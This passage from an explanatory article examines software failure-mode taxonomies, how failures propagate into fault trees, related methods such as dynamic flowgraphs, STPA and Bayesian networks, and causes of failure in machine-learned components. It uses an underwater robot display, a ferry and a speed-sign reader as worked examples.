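| Timing | Incorrect scheduling | A periodic output does not come at the expected moment | |
| Value | No value | The function provides no value | |
| Value | Incorrect value | The value is wrong | Too high, too low, opposite, zero |
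| Value | Out of range | The value lies outside the permitted limits | Limits of the data type, limits of the application |
| Value | Frozen value | The function gives the same value again and again | |
| Value | Noisy value | The value is not precise enough | |
| Value | Wrong data type | The value has the wrong form, such as text instead of a number | |
| Value | Non-numerical value | The software cannot treat the result as an ordinary number | Not a number, infinite, negative infinite |
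| Value | Wrong elements in a list | A list or similar structure has the wrong make-up | Too many, too few, wrong order, reversed order, wrong element addressed |
| Value | Correct value rejected | A validity check finds fault with a good value | |
| Value | Incorrect value accepted | A validity check passes a bad value | |
| Value | No validation | The program does not run the check | |

Thieme and colleagues give the number of failure modes as 29 in their abstract, but their tables list 28 main ones, and their stated group totals (six, seven, four and eleven) also add up to 28. They do not explain the difference.

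"Incorrect value" alone would cover most of the value group, but the classification divides it further because such a general entry often gives an analyst too little information. For example, a program can go on calculating with a temperature that is ten degrees too high, but it may not be able to calculate at all with "not a number". The classification divides "wrong output rate" for the same reason, since too many messages can overload a receiver while too few leave it with old data.

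### Thirty-six ways for "obtain data" to fail

A general failure mode becomes useful once the analyst applies it to a particular output in a particular situation. Thieme and colleagues assume that the robot is level and travelling north in semi-autonomous mode, with an object to its left. "Obtain data" should then give an orientation of [0, 0, 0], an operating mode of 1 and the collision candidates 66, 67, 76 and 77. It should also give the correct position, though they don't specify a figure. They list 36 specific failures against these expected outputs: six in the function group, five in the interaction group, nine in the timing group and 16 in the value group. The examples below come from their list, each with the general failure mode it illustrates.

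| Group | Specific failure | General failure mode |
|---|---|---|
| Function | The program does not convert the orientation from radians to degrees | Omission |
| Function | The program also converts the position, which needs no conversion | Additional functionality |
| Interaction | The program goes straight to "prepare the picture" and skips "determine the suggested action" | Incorrect call |
| Interaction | The program asks the database for the position under the wrong variable name | Failed interaction with a file or database |
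| Timing | The request for the orientation goes out 500 milliseconds late | Output at the wrong time |
| Timing | The program sends requests to the database too fast | Wrong output rate |
| Value | The operating mode is 2 instead of 1 | Incorrect value, too high |
| Value | The collision candidates include the code 68 | Out of range |
| Value | The collision candidates stay frozen at "none detected" | Frozen value |
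| Value | The position arrives in the order [z, x, y] instead of [x, y, z] | Wrong elements in a list |

Several of these make sense only with the datasheet. Each of the envelope's 64 blocks has a two-digit code that uses only the digits 0 to 7, so the code 68 is impossible. An operating mode of 2 is wrong only because the robot is in mode 1, and a range check would miss the error because 2 is a permitted value. The frozen list of collision candidates would also pass a range check, and it is more dangerous because an object is beside the robot.

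The late request shows why the analyst needs to know the surroundings as well as the program. The program should ask for data every 500 milliseconds, so this request is one full cycle late. In the companion article by Thieme and colleagues, the robot moves at 1.5 metres per second, and the edge of its safety envelope is 2.5 metres from its centre. In half a second the robot covers 0.75 metres, almost a third of that distance. The same delay would matter much less if the robot were barely moving.

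The effect of the missing conversion also depends on the robot's heading. If the robot heads east, its heading is π/2 radians, and a program that skipped the conversion would report 1.57 degrees instead of 90. In the assumed situation the robot heads north, so its heading is zero in both radians and degrees. If the program passes on the number it received, the output is right and nobody would notice the failure. Thieme and colleagues nevertheless give a wrongly oriented picture as the effect, which would be true of most other headings.

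Analysts can also choose how precise to make an entry. The list has separate entries for a late request and a request that is 500 milliseconds late. It also has separate entries for a heading that is wrong by 15 degrees and one that is wrong by 30, because Thieme and colleagues expect different errors to contribute differently to the risk. An analyst may only be able to write "incorrect value" early in a project, when nobody knows the expected values, but can add a number later.

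### Are the groups exclusive?

The authors wanted an unambiguous classification, and their third screening question was meant to remove duplicates. Their own example suggests that some remain.

If the database returns nothing and the program doesn't notice, the failure fits two entries in the list for "obtain data". It appears in the function group as a failure in failure handling, and in the value group as an empty value that the program accepts as correct. A third entry, "no value for AROV position", covers the same event without specifying whether the program notices. "Failure in failure handling" is also an odd label here, because the paper defines it as bad handling of failures that the program has detected.

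"No value" and "output not in time" are just as hard to tell apart. The first is explained as a function that provides no value, and the second as one that provides no output. The NRC staff had already met this difficulty when they tried to sort missing outputs into timing failures and value failures.

Analysts can also disagree about how to classify an ordinary wrong number. The correct heading in the example is zero, and the analysts describe headings of −15 and −30 degrees as "too high", although both are below zero. Another analyst might choose "too low", or "out of range", because the database supplies angles between zero and a full circle, and no correct conversion of such an angle gives a negative number. The operator sees the robot turned the wrong way by the same amount whichever label is used, but the totals for each category would depend on who classified the failures.

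In one entry in the interaction group, the program calls "prepare the picture" when it should call "determine the suggested action". In another, it does not call "determine the suggested action". Thieme and colleagues' general rule is that a program stalls when a function fails to call the next one, but they assume that this program continues with "prepare the picture". Under that assumption, the two entries describe the same event.

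Overlap does little harm while an analyst is searching for failures, and may even help, because an analyst who misses an event under one heading can find it under another. But when the entries go into a fault tree with probabilities, overlap causes the same double counting as a list that mixes causes, modes and effects.

The companion article offers a partial answer. Most function and interaction failures turn into value or timing failures at the function's output. For example, if the program fails to store the position, later functions receive no value. The article then traces each failure through the rest of the program and puts only the effects on the operator's screen into the fault tree. This merges failures that look the same to the operator. An analyst estimating how often the screen goes blank would still have to check that the failures behind it were different events before adding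 their probabilities.

### Is "incorrect functionality" a mode or a cause?

Thieme and colleagues list "incorrect functionality" as a failure mode because it is something the function does when it runs. They exclude "incorrect realization of a function", which appears in two of the older lists, because it originates in the development process and is therefore a cause rather than a failure mode.

A programmer can make a mistake years before the function first misbehaves, as happened with the logic missing from the UK flight-plan software. The evidence for each also differs, since a code review can reveal the mistake and a test run can reveal the misbehaviour.

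It works less well for an observer who sees only a function's inputs and outputs. The authors recommend that view for everything below the chosen level of detail, where they treat functions as "black boxes". Such an observer sees only a wrong value, a missing value or an unrequested output, and "incorrect functionality" is the cause of that output. In the example, the program stores values incorrectly, which makes them unavailable to later functions. Incorrect storage is a failure mode if the item under study is the storing operation, but a cause if it is the output of "obtain data".

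Every entry in the function group can be read as either a failure mode or a cause, so the classification does not remove the ambiguity between the two. It does limit the ambiguity to this group, and an analyst can deal with it by deciding in advance to define failure modes by the program's output. Processing failures are then treated as causes of value and timing failures, not as alternatives to them in the fault tree. The function group is still useful early in design, when an analyst may know that a program has to convert an angle but not what the resulting numbers will be.

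### How far should the analyst divide the software?

The paper gives no fixed level at which to stop dividing functions. It lists the maturity of the design and the purpose of the analysis as considerations, and acknowledges that finding a low enough level is challenging. It advises against going down to the code, because even medium-sized projects have tens of thousands of lines. Its analysis of the display stops at the five functions. Dividing "initialize" further, as a trial, gave parts that were already close to pseudocode, an informal outline of the program's instructions.

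The level at which the analyst stops dividing functions affects the classification as well as the workload. In the published analysis, the conversion from radians to degrees is one step inside "obtain data". If the analyst made it a separate function, omitting it would count as the failure of an entire function, and "obtain data" would only receive a wrong input. Two teams that stopped at different levels could therefore both apply the list correctly and produce different sets of failures.

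The amount of work grows quickly. The 36 failures belong to one function out of five, and Thieme and colleagues call even that set incomplete. If the other four functions produced as many, a program of 1,000 lines would have 180. At the same rate, a program of 50,000 lines would have 9,000, although a coarser division would reduce the number. Thieme and colleagues describe their process as "cumbersome", say that this is why they analysed only one function, and recommend developing software to automate it. Such software could also prevent errors like the one in their list, where a spurious output of the operating mode has the identifier for the position.

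A short list also makes probabilities easier to estimate. Idaho National Laboratory's *Software Failure Modes* uses only four failure modes in its calculation and divides each class of defect among them. For algorithm defects, the shares are about 22, 53, 12 and 13 per cent. With 28 failure modes, an analyst would need 28 such shares for every class of defect, and many would rest on very few cases. The longer list is better suited to finding failures than to counting them, so an analyst could search with it and then combine the results into broader categories.

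### What can one case study show?

Thieme, acting as the risk analyst, and a co-author who was a developer of the display carried out the analysis. They chose this program partly because they had access to its developers and partly because "all failure modes in the proposed taxonomy can be demonstrated". They later write that not all of them could be, since some were irrelevant and others would have been repetitive. The 36 entries cover 19 of the 28 main failure modes in the general list. The missing modes include both voting failures, wrong duration, incorrect scheduling and non-numerical values.

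The exercise shows that people who know the program well can use the list to identify specific, plausible failures. Thieme and colleagues also found that the display did not check whether incoming data were valid, had no watchdog to detect a hang, and gave the operator no failure messages. They conclude that checking the format and type of incoming data could prevent most of the failures they identified.

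It does not show that an independent team would find the same failures or sort them in the same way. It also does not show that an experienced developer would find more failures with the list than without it, because no one compared the two. There was no log of real failures to compare with the 36. The developer already knew how the program worked, so it is hard to tell how much came from the classification and how much from the developer.

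Thieme and colleagues answer some of these points. They acknowledge that the students had not followed a software-development standard, which left little documentation, but say that the developer supplied what was missing. They think the method always requires risk analysts and developers to share an understanding of the program. They expect the remaining failure modes to be applicable in the same way. They also believe the example is representative of safety-related software, but offer no evidence for this beyond the example itself, and they propose autonomous ships as a more demanding test.

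Ingrid Utne, one of the four authors, has since helped build a different taxonomy that deliberately includes causes and consequences. *Multi-level risk classification of distributed embedded software failures for autonomous systems* (Gomola, Kristensen and Utne, 2025) presents this taxonomy and applies it to the navigation and collision-avoidance functions of an autonomous ship. In *A novel STPA approach to software safety and security*, Gomola and Utne (2024) used seven categories from this line of work: resource exhaustion, behaviour, synchronization, data degradation, configuration, security and cascading failures. They turned the categories into guiding questions, such as whether a function has to perform heavy calculations, and identified 24 software failures in a ferry's navigation system.

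These categories are mixed by the standards of the 2020 classification, because resource exhaustion is a cause and a cascade is a way for failures to spread. But Gomola and Utne wanted to help designers find and prevent failures early, and a designer can act on a cause directly. If the ferry's computer could run out of capacity while projecting the paths of nearby vessels, the question about heavy calculations helps the designer find the problem and a remedy, such as limiting the number of vessels. The 2020 list has no entry for an overloaded computer. An analyst using it would record the result, a late or missing collision warning, which is the form needed for a fault tree.

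## How does a failed function become an event in a fault tree?

A failed function does no harm until something outside the program acts on its output, such as a valve or an operator reading a screen. The analyst must therefore follow each failure through the functions that run after it until it reaches an external interface, where the software meets an operator, a sensor, a database, hardware or other software. Thieme and colleagues call this *propagation*. Only the effect at the interface goes into the fault tree. Li and colleagues had put failure modes into the trees directly, which Thieme and colleagues argue can leave out some of the consequences.

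### The seven steps

1. Define the scope. The analyst describes the software, its purpose and the situation in which it works, and chooses a level of detail.
2. Divide the software into functions and draw a model of them. One kind of line shows data passing between functions, and another shows dependencies without data, such as one function calling the next. A boundary separates the functions from the external interfaces.
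3. List the failure modes of each function and give each one an identifier.
4. Propagate each failure until it has affected every interface it can reach.
5. Put the effects into a fault tree or event tree, together with hardware failures and human errors.
6. Propose improvements to the software, the hardware or the operator's interface.
7. Update the analysis when the software or its use changes.

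In this process, any output that differs from the expected one counts as a failure, whether or not it is dangerous. The context from the first step then determines which failures matter.

If the program runs in a loop, the analyst has to follow the loop through at least one more cycle in the fourth step. A function may produce a bad value after the other functions have already used the good value from the previous cycle, so the failure has no visible effect until the next cycle.

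### Rules for following a failure

For every failure mode in their classification, Thieme and colleagues give a rule for what the next function will experience. These are some of the rules, in simplified form:

| Failure in one function | What it becomes further on |
|---|---|
| The function, or part of it, does not run | No value or a wrong value |
| The function does something extra | A wrong value, or an output that nobody requested |
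| The function does not call the next one | No value or an output that misses its time, because the program stalls |
| Simultaneous functions have the wrong priority | A late output |
| The program cannot use a file or database | Usually no value |
| A value is outside the permitted range | A wrong value, after the software moves it to the nearest permitted one |
| A value is frozen | A wrong value |

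An omission can produce either missing or incorrect output because a function can leave out all of its work or only a step. If "obtain data" does not run, later functions receive no data. If it runs but skips the conversion from radians to degrees, they receive a number in the wrong unit.

When a value is missing, the next function may wait for it, which makes its own output late, or use a preset value, which is probably wrong. The same omission can therefore reach the operator as missing, late or wrong information, and the analyst must know the receiving function's design to tell which.

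The rules for value and timing failures come mostly from Wei's dissertation, *A Study of Software Input Failure Propagation Mechanisms*. Those for function and interaction failures are the team's own assessment, and the article reports no test of them on running software. At least one looks like a mistake, because it treats an empty file like a list with too many elements, a failure that often has no effect. A list with too few elements would be the natural comparison.

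### What happens to a late output

The effect of a timing failure depends on the program's protection against it. Thieme and colleagues distinguish three designs.

| Protection | If the output is late | If the output is early |
|---|---|---|
| None | The delay passes on unchanged | The next function does not register the output and gets no value |
| A watchdog timer or similar | The software stops the operation once the delay exceeds a set limit | The software detects the failure and stops the operation |
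| Detection and recovery | Past the limit, the software uses a standard value or behaviour instead | The software stores the value until it is needed |

In an invented example, a vehicle moves at 1.5 metres per second and its position arrives two seconds late, when the limit is one second. A program without protection shows the position two seconds late. A program with a watchdog stops, and the operator sees nothing new. A program with recovery might substitute the last known position, and the screen would then show the vehicle three metres from where it is. These are three different events in a fault tree: late information, no information and wrong information. A half-second delay would be within the limit and go unnoticed in all three programs.

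Recovery keeps the program running but turns a timing failure into a value failure, which may be harder for an operator to notice. Adding a watchdog also moves some failures from the tree's branch for late information to its branch for missing information, which is one reason for the seventh step.

When data arrive faster than the program reads them, the buffer where they wait fills up. If the full buffer rejects new data, the program can miss an event. If it discards old data, the program reads a different value from the one it expects.

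### From "obtain data" to the operator's screen

The case study applies these rules to the display for the underwater robot. The robot passes another structure on its way from its garage on the seabed to a work site, so the display should recommend an evasive manoeuvre. The table traces three of the 36 failures of "obtain data".

| Failure | "Determine the suggested action" | "Prepare the picture" | Operator's screen |
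|---|---|---|---|
| The list of collision candidates is frozen at "none detected" | Suggests no action | Highlights no blocks | Shows that no action is needed and that there are no collision candidates |
| The program does not call "determine the suggested action" | Does not run | Runs without a suggestion | Shows everything correctly except the suggested action, which is missing |
| The request for the orientation goes out 500 milliseconds late | Finishes 500 milliseconds late | Finishes 500 milliseconds late | Updates 500 milliseconds late |

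When the list freezes, the screen looks exactly as it would in open water. When the program skips the call, the operator still sees red blocks on the side of the structure and can work out what to do.

The result for the skipped call depends on the analysts' assumption that this program continues instead of stalling. If the program also kept its last suggestion in memory, the screen might show old advice instead of none. The analysts do list old advice, but as the effect of a different failure, in which the program prepares the picture before it determines the action.

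Only the orientation request is late, but it delays the whole screen because the functions run one after another. The display has no watchdog, so the delay passes through it unchanged. During the delay, the robot travels 0.75 metres at 1.5 metres per second. The distance from its centre to the edge of its safety envelope is 2.5 metres.

Even without a failure, the display requests data only every half second. In the worst case, an obstacle enters the envelope just after a request, and the robot travels 0.75 metres before the next one. The delay increases this to 1.5 metres. If the robot is heading straight for the obstacle, 1.0 metre of the original 2.5 is left, or about 0.67 seconds of travel, compared with 1.17 seconds without the delay. The real margin is smaller because the robot's hull extends beyond its centre, the software needs time to process the data, and the operator needs time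 to react.

Eight of the 36 failures, and one version of a ninth, look the same to the operator. The screen shows no new information, which the operator experiences as a crash or a hang. For example, the impossible block code 68 stops the program because "determine the suggested action" cannot interpret it and nothing checks that the code is in range.

A single propagation step can change which events belong in a fault tree. The robot's operating mode can be 0 (manual), 1 (semi-autonomous) or 2 (autonomous). In one failure, the software receives the mode as 2,147,483,648. The analysts expect it to change this to the closest permitted value, which they give as 0. The closest is 2, unless the number first wraps round to a negative one, as it can when a computer stores it in 32 bits. The analysts do not say whether they assumed this. Whether the result is 0 or 2 affects the fault tree, because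 they included an event in which the screen wrongly shows "autonomous" and left out one in which it wrongly shows "manual".

### The fault tree for a collision

The unwanted event at the top of the tree is a collision with a subsea structure during transit. A software effect leads to it only in combination with something the operator does or fails to do. In simplified form, the tree that Thieme and colleagues describe looks like this:

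- The robot collides with a structure (OR)
  - The robot's control system fails (not analysed further)
  - The operator makes an error in planning or entering the route (not analysed further)
  - Late information (AND)
    - The screen updates late or at irregular intervals
    - The operator does not avoid the structure in time
  - Wrong information (AND)
    - The screen shows a wrong position, heading or operating mode
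    - The operator trusts it and does not use other information
  - Missing information (AND)
    - The screen shows nothing new, or no new position
    - The operator depends heavily on the display, for example because visibility is poor
    - The operator continues the mission anyway

The 500-millisecond delay counts as late information, the frozen list as wrong information, and the missing suggestion as missing information.

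The team left some effects out of the tree. It excluded early updates, which are harmless or even helpful, and a screen that wrongly shows manual mode, which should prompt the operator to act. It also excluded a heading error of 15 degrees, which falls within the robot's normal variation, but included an error of 30 degrees because the operator might respond with a manoeuvre that causes a collision. Each of these decisions is a judgement about human behaviour that the case study did not test with operators.

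The tree is qualitative. Thieme and colleagues leave probabilities to later work, which they suggest could use expert judgement or software reliability models. They also do not report the tree's *minimal cut sets*, the smallest combinations of basic events that are enough to cause the collision, but they recommend finding them and dealing with the most critical ones first.

They nevertheless call failures that crash or hang the program the most critical, though their own tree gives some reason to doubt this. A crash leads to a collision only if the operator needs the display and carries on without it, while the frozen list requires only that the operator believe the screen. However, a hung program may leave its last picture on the screen, and an operator who does not notice would be misled in much the same way. The analysis puts "no information displayed" and "no information updated" in one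 category, although the operator may react to them very differently.

An analyst who later adds probabilities must also account for dependence between the software and the operator. A screen that shows a clear path gives the operator a reason not to look elsewhere. Multiplying the probability of a frozen list by an operator's average rate of inattention would therefore underestimate the probability of both occurring together.

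### Adding time with the dynamic flowgraph method

Thieme and colleagues concede that their process only partly represents behaviour over time. A fault tree can contain the event "list frozen", but it usually does not specify when the list froze. The screen shows a clear path if the list froze before the structure entered the safety envelope, but keeps showing the danger if it froze afterwards.

The dynamic flowgraph method can separate these cases. In *The dynamic flowgraph methodology for assessing the dependability of embedded software systems*, Garrett, Guarro and Apostolakis (1995) gave it two goals, to find out how a given event could happen and to decide what to test. The analyst represents the system as a network of variables, each with a few possible states, and divides time into steps. Decision tables specify how the states at one step determine those at the next. The model covers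 the software and the equipment it controls, and can include people and the environment.

Yau, Dixon and Guarro (2014), in *Application of the Dynamic Flowgraph Methodology*, explain how a computer can then search the model backward or forward. A backward search starts from an unwanted event and finds the combinations and sequences of states that lead to it, as a fault tree does. A forward search starts from one or more failures and finds their effects, as FMEA does. An analyst normally needs a separate fault tree for each unwanted event, but one flowgraph model can cover many. For the display, a backward search could start from "the screen shows no obstacle now, and a structure is inside the envelope now" and would show that the list must have frozen before the structure came within range.

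Yau and colleagues applied the method to a test problem from Idaho National Laboratory, in which a spacecraft with five ion thrusters alternates between propulsion and coasting. The model records earlier failures, so a thruster lost in the first phase is still missing in the third, which needs three working thrusters. The problem mainly concerns hardware, so it shows how the method handles time but provides little evidence about software.

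It also shows how many time steps such detail can require. The mission lasts 78,000 hours, and fitting its phases exactly would have taken 390 steps of 200 hours. That was beyond the scope of the study, so the team shifted the ends of two phases by 200 hours each and used 78 steps of 1,000 hours. Representing a half-second delay in the underwater display would require steps of at most half a second, so an hour's transit would need at least 7,200 of them. An analyst might be able to model only the last few seconds before a collision instead.

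Thieme and colleagues criticize the method for giving no way to identify the causes of failures, but Yau and colleagues describe backward searches that end in root causes, including errors in control logic. Both can be right if the method finds only causes that the analyst has modeled as states. A list of failure modes could help the analyst decide which states to include.

Earlier work for the NRC used subjective criteria, based on reported experience, to rank methods for modelling digital control systems. The dynamic flowgraph method and the Markov method ranked highest. The Markov method describes a system as moving between states with given probabilities. That work also called for a common test system for comparing such methods, and a later report defined one based on the controller that feeds water to a reactor's steam generators.

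### NASA's context-based method

NASA's guide to PRA recommends the Context-based Software Risk Model, which combines several techniques. As Yau and colleagues describe it, the analyst chooses a suitable tool for each part of an accident scenario. Ordinary event trees and fault trees are usually enough where events either happen or do not and their timing doesn't matter. Where software interacts with equipment over time, the analyst can build a flowgraph model and feed its results back into the trees.

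For the robot, an ordinary tree could cover a broken thruster or a lost cable, and a flowgraph model could cover the few seconds in which the display, the operator and the approaching structure affect one another. This limits the extra work to the parts that need it. But the analyst has to recognize those parts in advance, and an unsuspected interaction would stay in the ordinary tree.

Yau and colleagues say that the time saved in later analyses more than makes up for the effort of building a flowgraph model of a critical system. Their article does not measure the time saved, so this is an opinion, though an informed one because Guarro, a co-author, helped develop the method.

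### Injecting failures into a simulation

Engineers can cause a failure deliberately and observe its effects instead of working them out by hand. Thieme and colleagues report that Wei, Rodriguez and Smidts did this in 2010 by applying selected failure modes to some of a program's functions in a simulation.

Deliberately causing a failure in a running program can answer questions that rules don't. The underwater display already existed as a working program, so its developers could have skipped the call to "determine the suggested action" and seen whether the program stalled, left the suggestion blank or repeated an old one. They could also have entered the impossible operating mode and read what appeared on the screen.

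Injection needs finished software, so it cannot guide an early design. It also shows only the effects of failures that someone chooses to inject, in situations that the simulation includes. It works well alongside propagation rules, because the rules can identify the failures that seem most dangerous and injection can check whether the predictions hold.

A related technique, the failure propagation and simulation approach, simulates a model of the system's functions and can reveal effects that appear only after a delay. Thieme and colleagues judge that it meets all their requirements, but the analyst still has to identify the failures and define separately how each function passes them on.

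### Unsafe commands without any failure

All these methods start from something that has gone wrong or search for it. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) instead examines how a system is controlled. The analyst first defines the losses to avoid, such as a collision, and the hazardous situations that could lead to them. Next, the analyst diagrams the controllers, which may be people or programs, with the commands they give and the feedback they receive. For each command, or *control action*, the analyst identifies when it would be unsafe, then works out scenarios that could lead to the unsafe command.

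STPA has four kinds of unsafe control action. The examples below apply them to the recommendation of an evasive manoeuvre by the underwater display.

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Not provided | The display recommends nothing although a structure is close |
| Provided when it is unsafe | The display recommends a turn towards a second structure |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The recommendation appears after the robot can no longer turn away |
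| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The recommendation disappears before the robot has passed the structure |

Several of these resemble value and timing failures, but STPA does not require any part to have failed. For example, the display might recommend a left turn just as the robot's collision-avoidance system correctly begins a right turn. Both would be working as specified, so a search through the failure modes of "obtain data" would find no failure.

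STPA does not give probabilities, and it covers little of what happens inside a program. According to Gomola and Utne, the method offers little guidance on unsafe control actions caused by software failures, and its control diagram can become unmanageable if the analyst includes every detail of the software.

### A software failure list inside STPA

Gomola and Utne keep the overall structure of STPA but add diagrams of the order in which software functions exchange data. They also add 37 yes-or-no questions about the functions, commands and controllers. A "yes" means a failure is possible, and the analyst records its cause, its path through the software, its consequences and whether the software can recover from it.

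The case study is a real Norwegian ferry, anonymized, that carries up to 600 passengers and 200 cars. The model of its navigation system has nine controllers, 22 software functions and 57 control actions. Of the 24 software failures identified, 19 begin in the function that predicts where nearby vessels will go. The other five result when these failures spread to the function that calculates collision risk.

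They trace one of these failures to a collision:

1. The ferry is steering itself in thick fog, on a collision course with another vessel.
2. The software omits the other vessel's predicted path.
3. The function that calculates collision risk therefore raises no warning about that vessel.
4. Without a warning, the software does not plan a new route.
5. It also does not hand control back to the navigator.
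6. The navigator sees no warning on the screen and cannot see the vessel through the fog.
7. The vessels come too close to avoid each other, and they collide.

The fifth step matters for the fault tree because the switch to manual control, a safeguard, depends on the warning that the prediction failure suppresses. If the prediction failure occurs and persists, the safeguard is certain to fail too in this scenario. An analyst who misses this dependence might place the two failures under an AND gate and wrongly multiply their separate probabilities. The dependence is visible only when the analyst follows the prediction failure through the software.

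The scenario also depends on a broken operating rule. The ferry should use the system only when visibility is above half a nautical mile, a distance it covers in two and a half minutes at its average speed of 12 knots. Gomola and Utne treat the fog as a starting condition and assume that the software did not enforce the rule.

The functions run repeatedly, so most of the failures can disappear in the next cycle if their cause does. The collision happens only if the software does not recover before the point of no return. Failures from configuration changes or attacks do not disappear this way, because their causes remain in place. An ordinary fault tree does not record this distinction, although it affects how long a failure remains dangerous.

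Gomola and Utne compared their results with those of ordinary STPA studies of autonomous ships and found much more detail about software in their own. One earlier study, for instance, listed incorrect distances to obstacles as an unsafe result but did not trace the error from function to function. The earlier studies covered other systems and had other aims, so the comparison does not show how much of the extra detail comes from the questions. Gomola and Utne could not estimate how often the failures occur because they had no suitable data. They suggest that their scenarios could supply the events for an event tree or a Bayesian network.

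### From two lists to a Bayesian network

*Integrating Software FMEA and STPA* (2023) takes that further step for the navigation software of an autonomous ship. A *Bayesian network* is a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity and arrows run from causes to effects. Each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of states of its direct causes, its "parents". The probability of a complete set of states is the product of the entries that apply:

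p(x₁, …, x_D) = p(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × p(x_D | parents of x_D)

Such a network could represent the dependence between the underwater display and its operator. If V is visibility, S what the screen shows, O the operator's response and C whether the robot collides, a simple version is

p(V, S, O, C) = p(V) × p(S) × p(O | V, S) × p(C | O).

The third term lets the analyst assign a higher probability to the operator doing nothing when the water is murky and the screen shows a clear path than when the screen is blank. A fault tree that treats the software and the operator as independent cannot represent this difference.

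The ship study focused on the module that detects obstacles and analysed it with two methods. The software FMEA produced seven failure modes, including missed obstacles, false alarms, wrong classification and delay. STPA produced ten unsafe control actions and 20 scenarios that could lead to them. The team merged matching entries, which avoids counting the same event twice. For example, both methods had found that obstacle information could come too late, and this became a single node.

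The study compares the two methods more directly than Gomola and Utne's because both covered the same module. Only the FMEA identified an unstable algorithm and inadequate coverage of the surroundings. It also recorded ways to detect failures, which get less emphasis in STPA because analysts assume that safeguards may not work. Only the STPA identified that the information could be incomplete, or inconsistent in that the module detects an object one moment and misses it the next. But the same team carried out both analyses, and a different team might have found inconsistent detections with FMEA too.

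The network has no probabilities yet, because the team could not get enough data. As a demonstration, four experts scored each failure mode in the FMEA for severity (1 to 5), likelihood (1 to 3) and difficulty of detection (1 to 5). Multiplying the scores gives a priority between 1 and 75, which can help a team decide what to fix first. The priority cannot replace a probability in a network or fault tree, since a severe failure that is easy to detect can score the same as a minor one that is hard to detect.

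*Integrating Software FMEA and STPA* also differs from the underwater case in that the ship's obstacle detection relies on machine learning. Both methods identified too little variety in the training data as a possible cause of wrong classifications. The study notes that incorrect labels, biased data and the choice of learning algorithm could also be dangerous, but its analysis does not include them.

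## What causes a learned component to fail?

Too little variety in training data differs from a coding error as a cause of failure because it is not a defect in any line of the program. An invented component that reads speed-limit signs for a car's cruise control shows where such causes arise. A camera supplies a picture, and ordinary code crops it to the sign. The learned part, a neural network, gives each possible limit a score, and more ordinary code passes the highest-scoring limit to the cruise control.

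To build the network, engineers collect pictures of signs, and annotators label each picture with the correct limit. A training program then adjusts the parameters to reduce a *loss function*, a number that measures how far the network's answers are from the labels. The engineers hold back some labelled pictures for testing. When the network does well enough on those, they freeze its parameters and install it in the car.

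### From data collection to the road

| Stage | Cause of failure | In the sign reader |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Missing cases | Nobody photographed signs partly covered by snow |
| Labelling | Wrong labels | Annotators labelled "end of 80" signs as "80" |
| Collecting and training | Misleading correlation | Almost every "120" picture also shows a motorway barrier |
| Training | An objective that differs from the task | The loss function treats all misreadings as equally bad |
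| Use | Changed environment | The manufacturer fits a different camera |
| Any stage | Ordinary bug | Code reports the wrong entry from the list of limits |

A large collection of data can still have gaps. If snow partly covers one sign in a thousand over the year, 50,000 pictures taken at random times include about 50 snow-covered signs, but 50,000 taken between May and September include none. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a study for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, describes a conflict between matching normal operation and including enough examples of unusual events, which may be the dangerous ones. Engineers can add examples, such as extra leaks for a leak detector, but the data then no longer show how often leaks occur.

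Wrong labels do the most harm when they follow a pattern. Suppose the instructions lead annotators to label every "end of 80" sign as "80", and these signs make up 100 of 2,000 test pictures. A network that learns this mistake but reads every other sign correctly scores 100% on the test despite misreading 5% of the signs, while one that reads all 2,000 correctly scores only 95%. Engineers often split a single collection of data into training and test sets, and Adelard warns that such a test cannot reveal a flaw that both sets share.

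A network can also give correct answers for a bad reason. Adelard's example is a system that should detect anomalies in X-ray images but instead learns to recognize the name of the hospital that sent most of the positive cases. Similarly, the sign reader might learn to associate a motorway barrier with a limit of 120 and then miss a temporary limit of 60 at roadworks.

Adelard calls the hospital example *overfitting*, which means that a model fits its training data too closely and does badly on new data. The term covers two problems that need different tests. A network that has memorized accidental details of individual pictures does badly on pictures the engineers kept out of training. But if the network has learned to recognize a hospital's name, it does well on new pictures from the same hospitals and fails only on pictures from other hospitals.

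Even with perfect data, the training objective can be wrong. Suppose a blurred sign is "80" with probability 0.6 and "30" with probability 0.4. A network trained to be right as often as possible should answer "80". But if reading a 30 as an 80 does ten times as much harm as the opposite mistake, the expected harm is 0.4 × 10 = 4 for answering "80" and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for answering "30". Engineers can correct for this by penalizing dangerous mistakes more heavily in training, if someone has worked out which mistakes are dangerous.

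The environment can change after the car goes on sale. A new camera may render colours differently, or a road authority may introduce electronic signs with bright digits on a black background. Either change gives the unchanged network different inputs. In *Application of artificial intelligence technologies and machine learning for nuclear power plants*, a review for the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority, Håkansson and Blackett (2025) use the term "measurement bias" for a significant difference between the conditions during data collection and those during operation.

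Ordinary bugs can also cause failures. If the code after the network is off by one position in the list of speed limits, the car reports "50" whenever the network chooses "30". A programmer can find that mistake by reading the code. A bug in the training program is harder to find because that program is not in the car. If it swapped red and blue in every training picture, the network would have learned from signs with blue rims, and reviewing the car's code would not reveal the mistake.

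### How these failures differ from coding errors

After the UK flight-plan failure, NATS could compare the code with the design requirements and find the missing logic. Engineers cannot check the sign reader this way. They can require it to report the number on the sign, but they cannot write down which combinations of pixels make up a "30" in every kind of light and weather. The component has to learn this from examples, so Adelard describes the training data as its specification. Adelard adds that if engineers could state the correct output for every input, they probably would not need machine learning.

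How much this matters depends on the task. If a component classifies pictures of signs, an analyst can still recognize a wrong output, because anyone can see what the answer should have been. If it predicts when a pump will need maintenance, the right answer may be unknown when the prediction is made.

It is also unclear what counts as a fault in a learned component. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) adopts definitions from a software-engineering standard, which defines a fault as the manifestation of an error in software and a failure as the inability to perform a function within specified limits. If a network misreads snowy signs, there may be no single parameter that an engineer could identify as the mistake. Adelard considers the idea of a fault inside such a component "contestable" and uses "error" for any behaviour that does not meet the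 design intent.

The words "within specified limits" are also hard to apply to a classifier. No classifier is right every time, so a realistic requirement might be that it reads 99% of signs correctly. One misread sign is then within the limits, even if it makes the car speed past a school. Thieme and colleagues avoid this problem by counting any output that differs from the expected one as a failure.

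Engineers usually try to prevent software failures by following a careful process. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020) argue in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* that this is not enough for a learned component. Its output can be wrong even if engineers carried out every step reliably, because the network generalizes from a finite set of examples.

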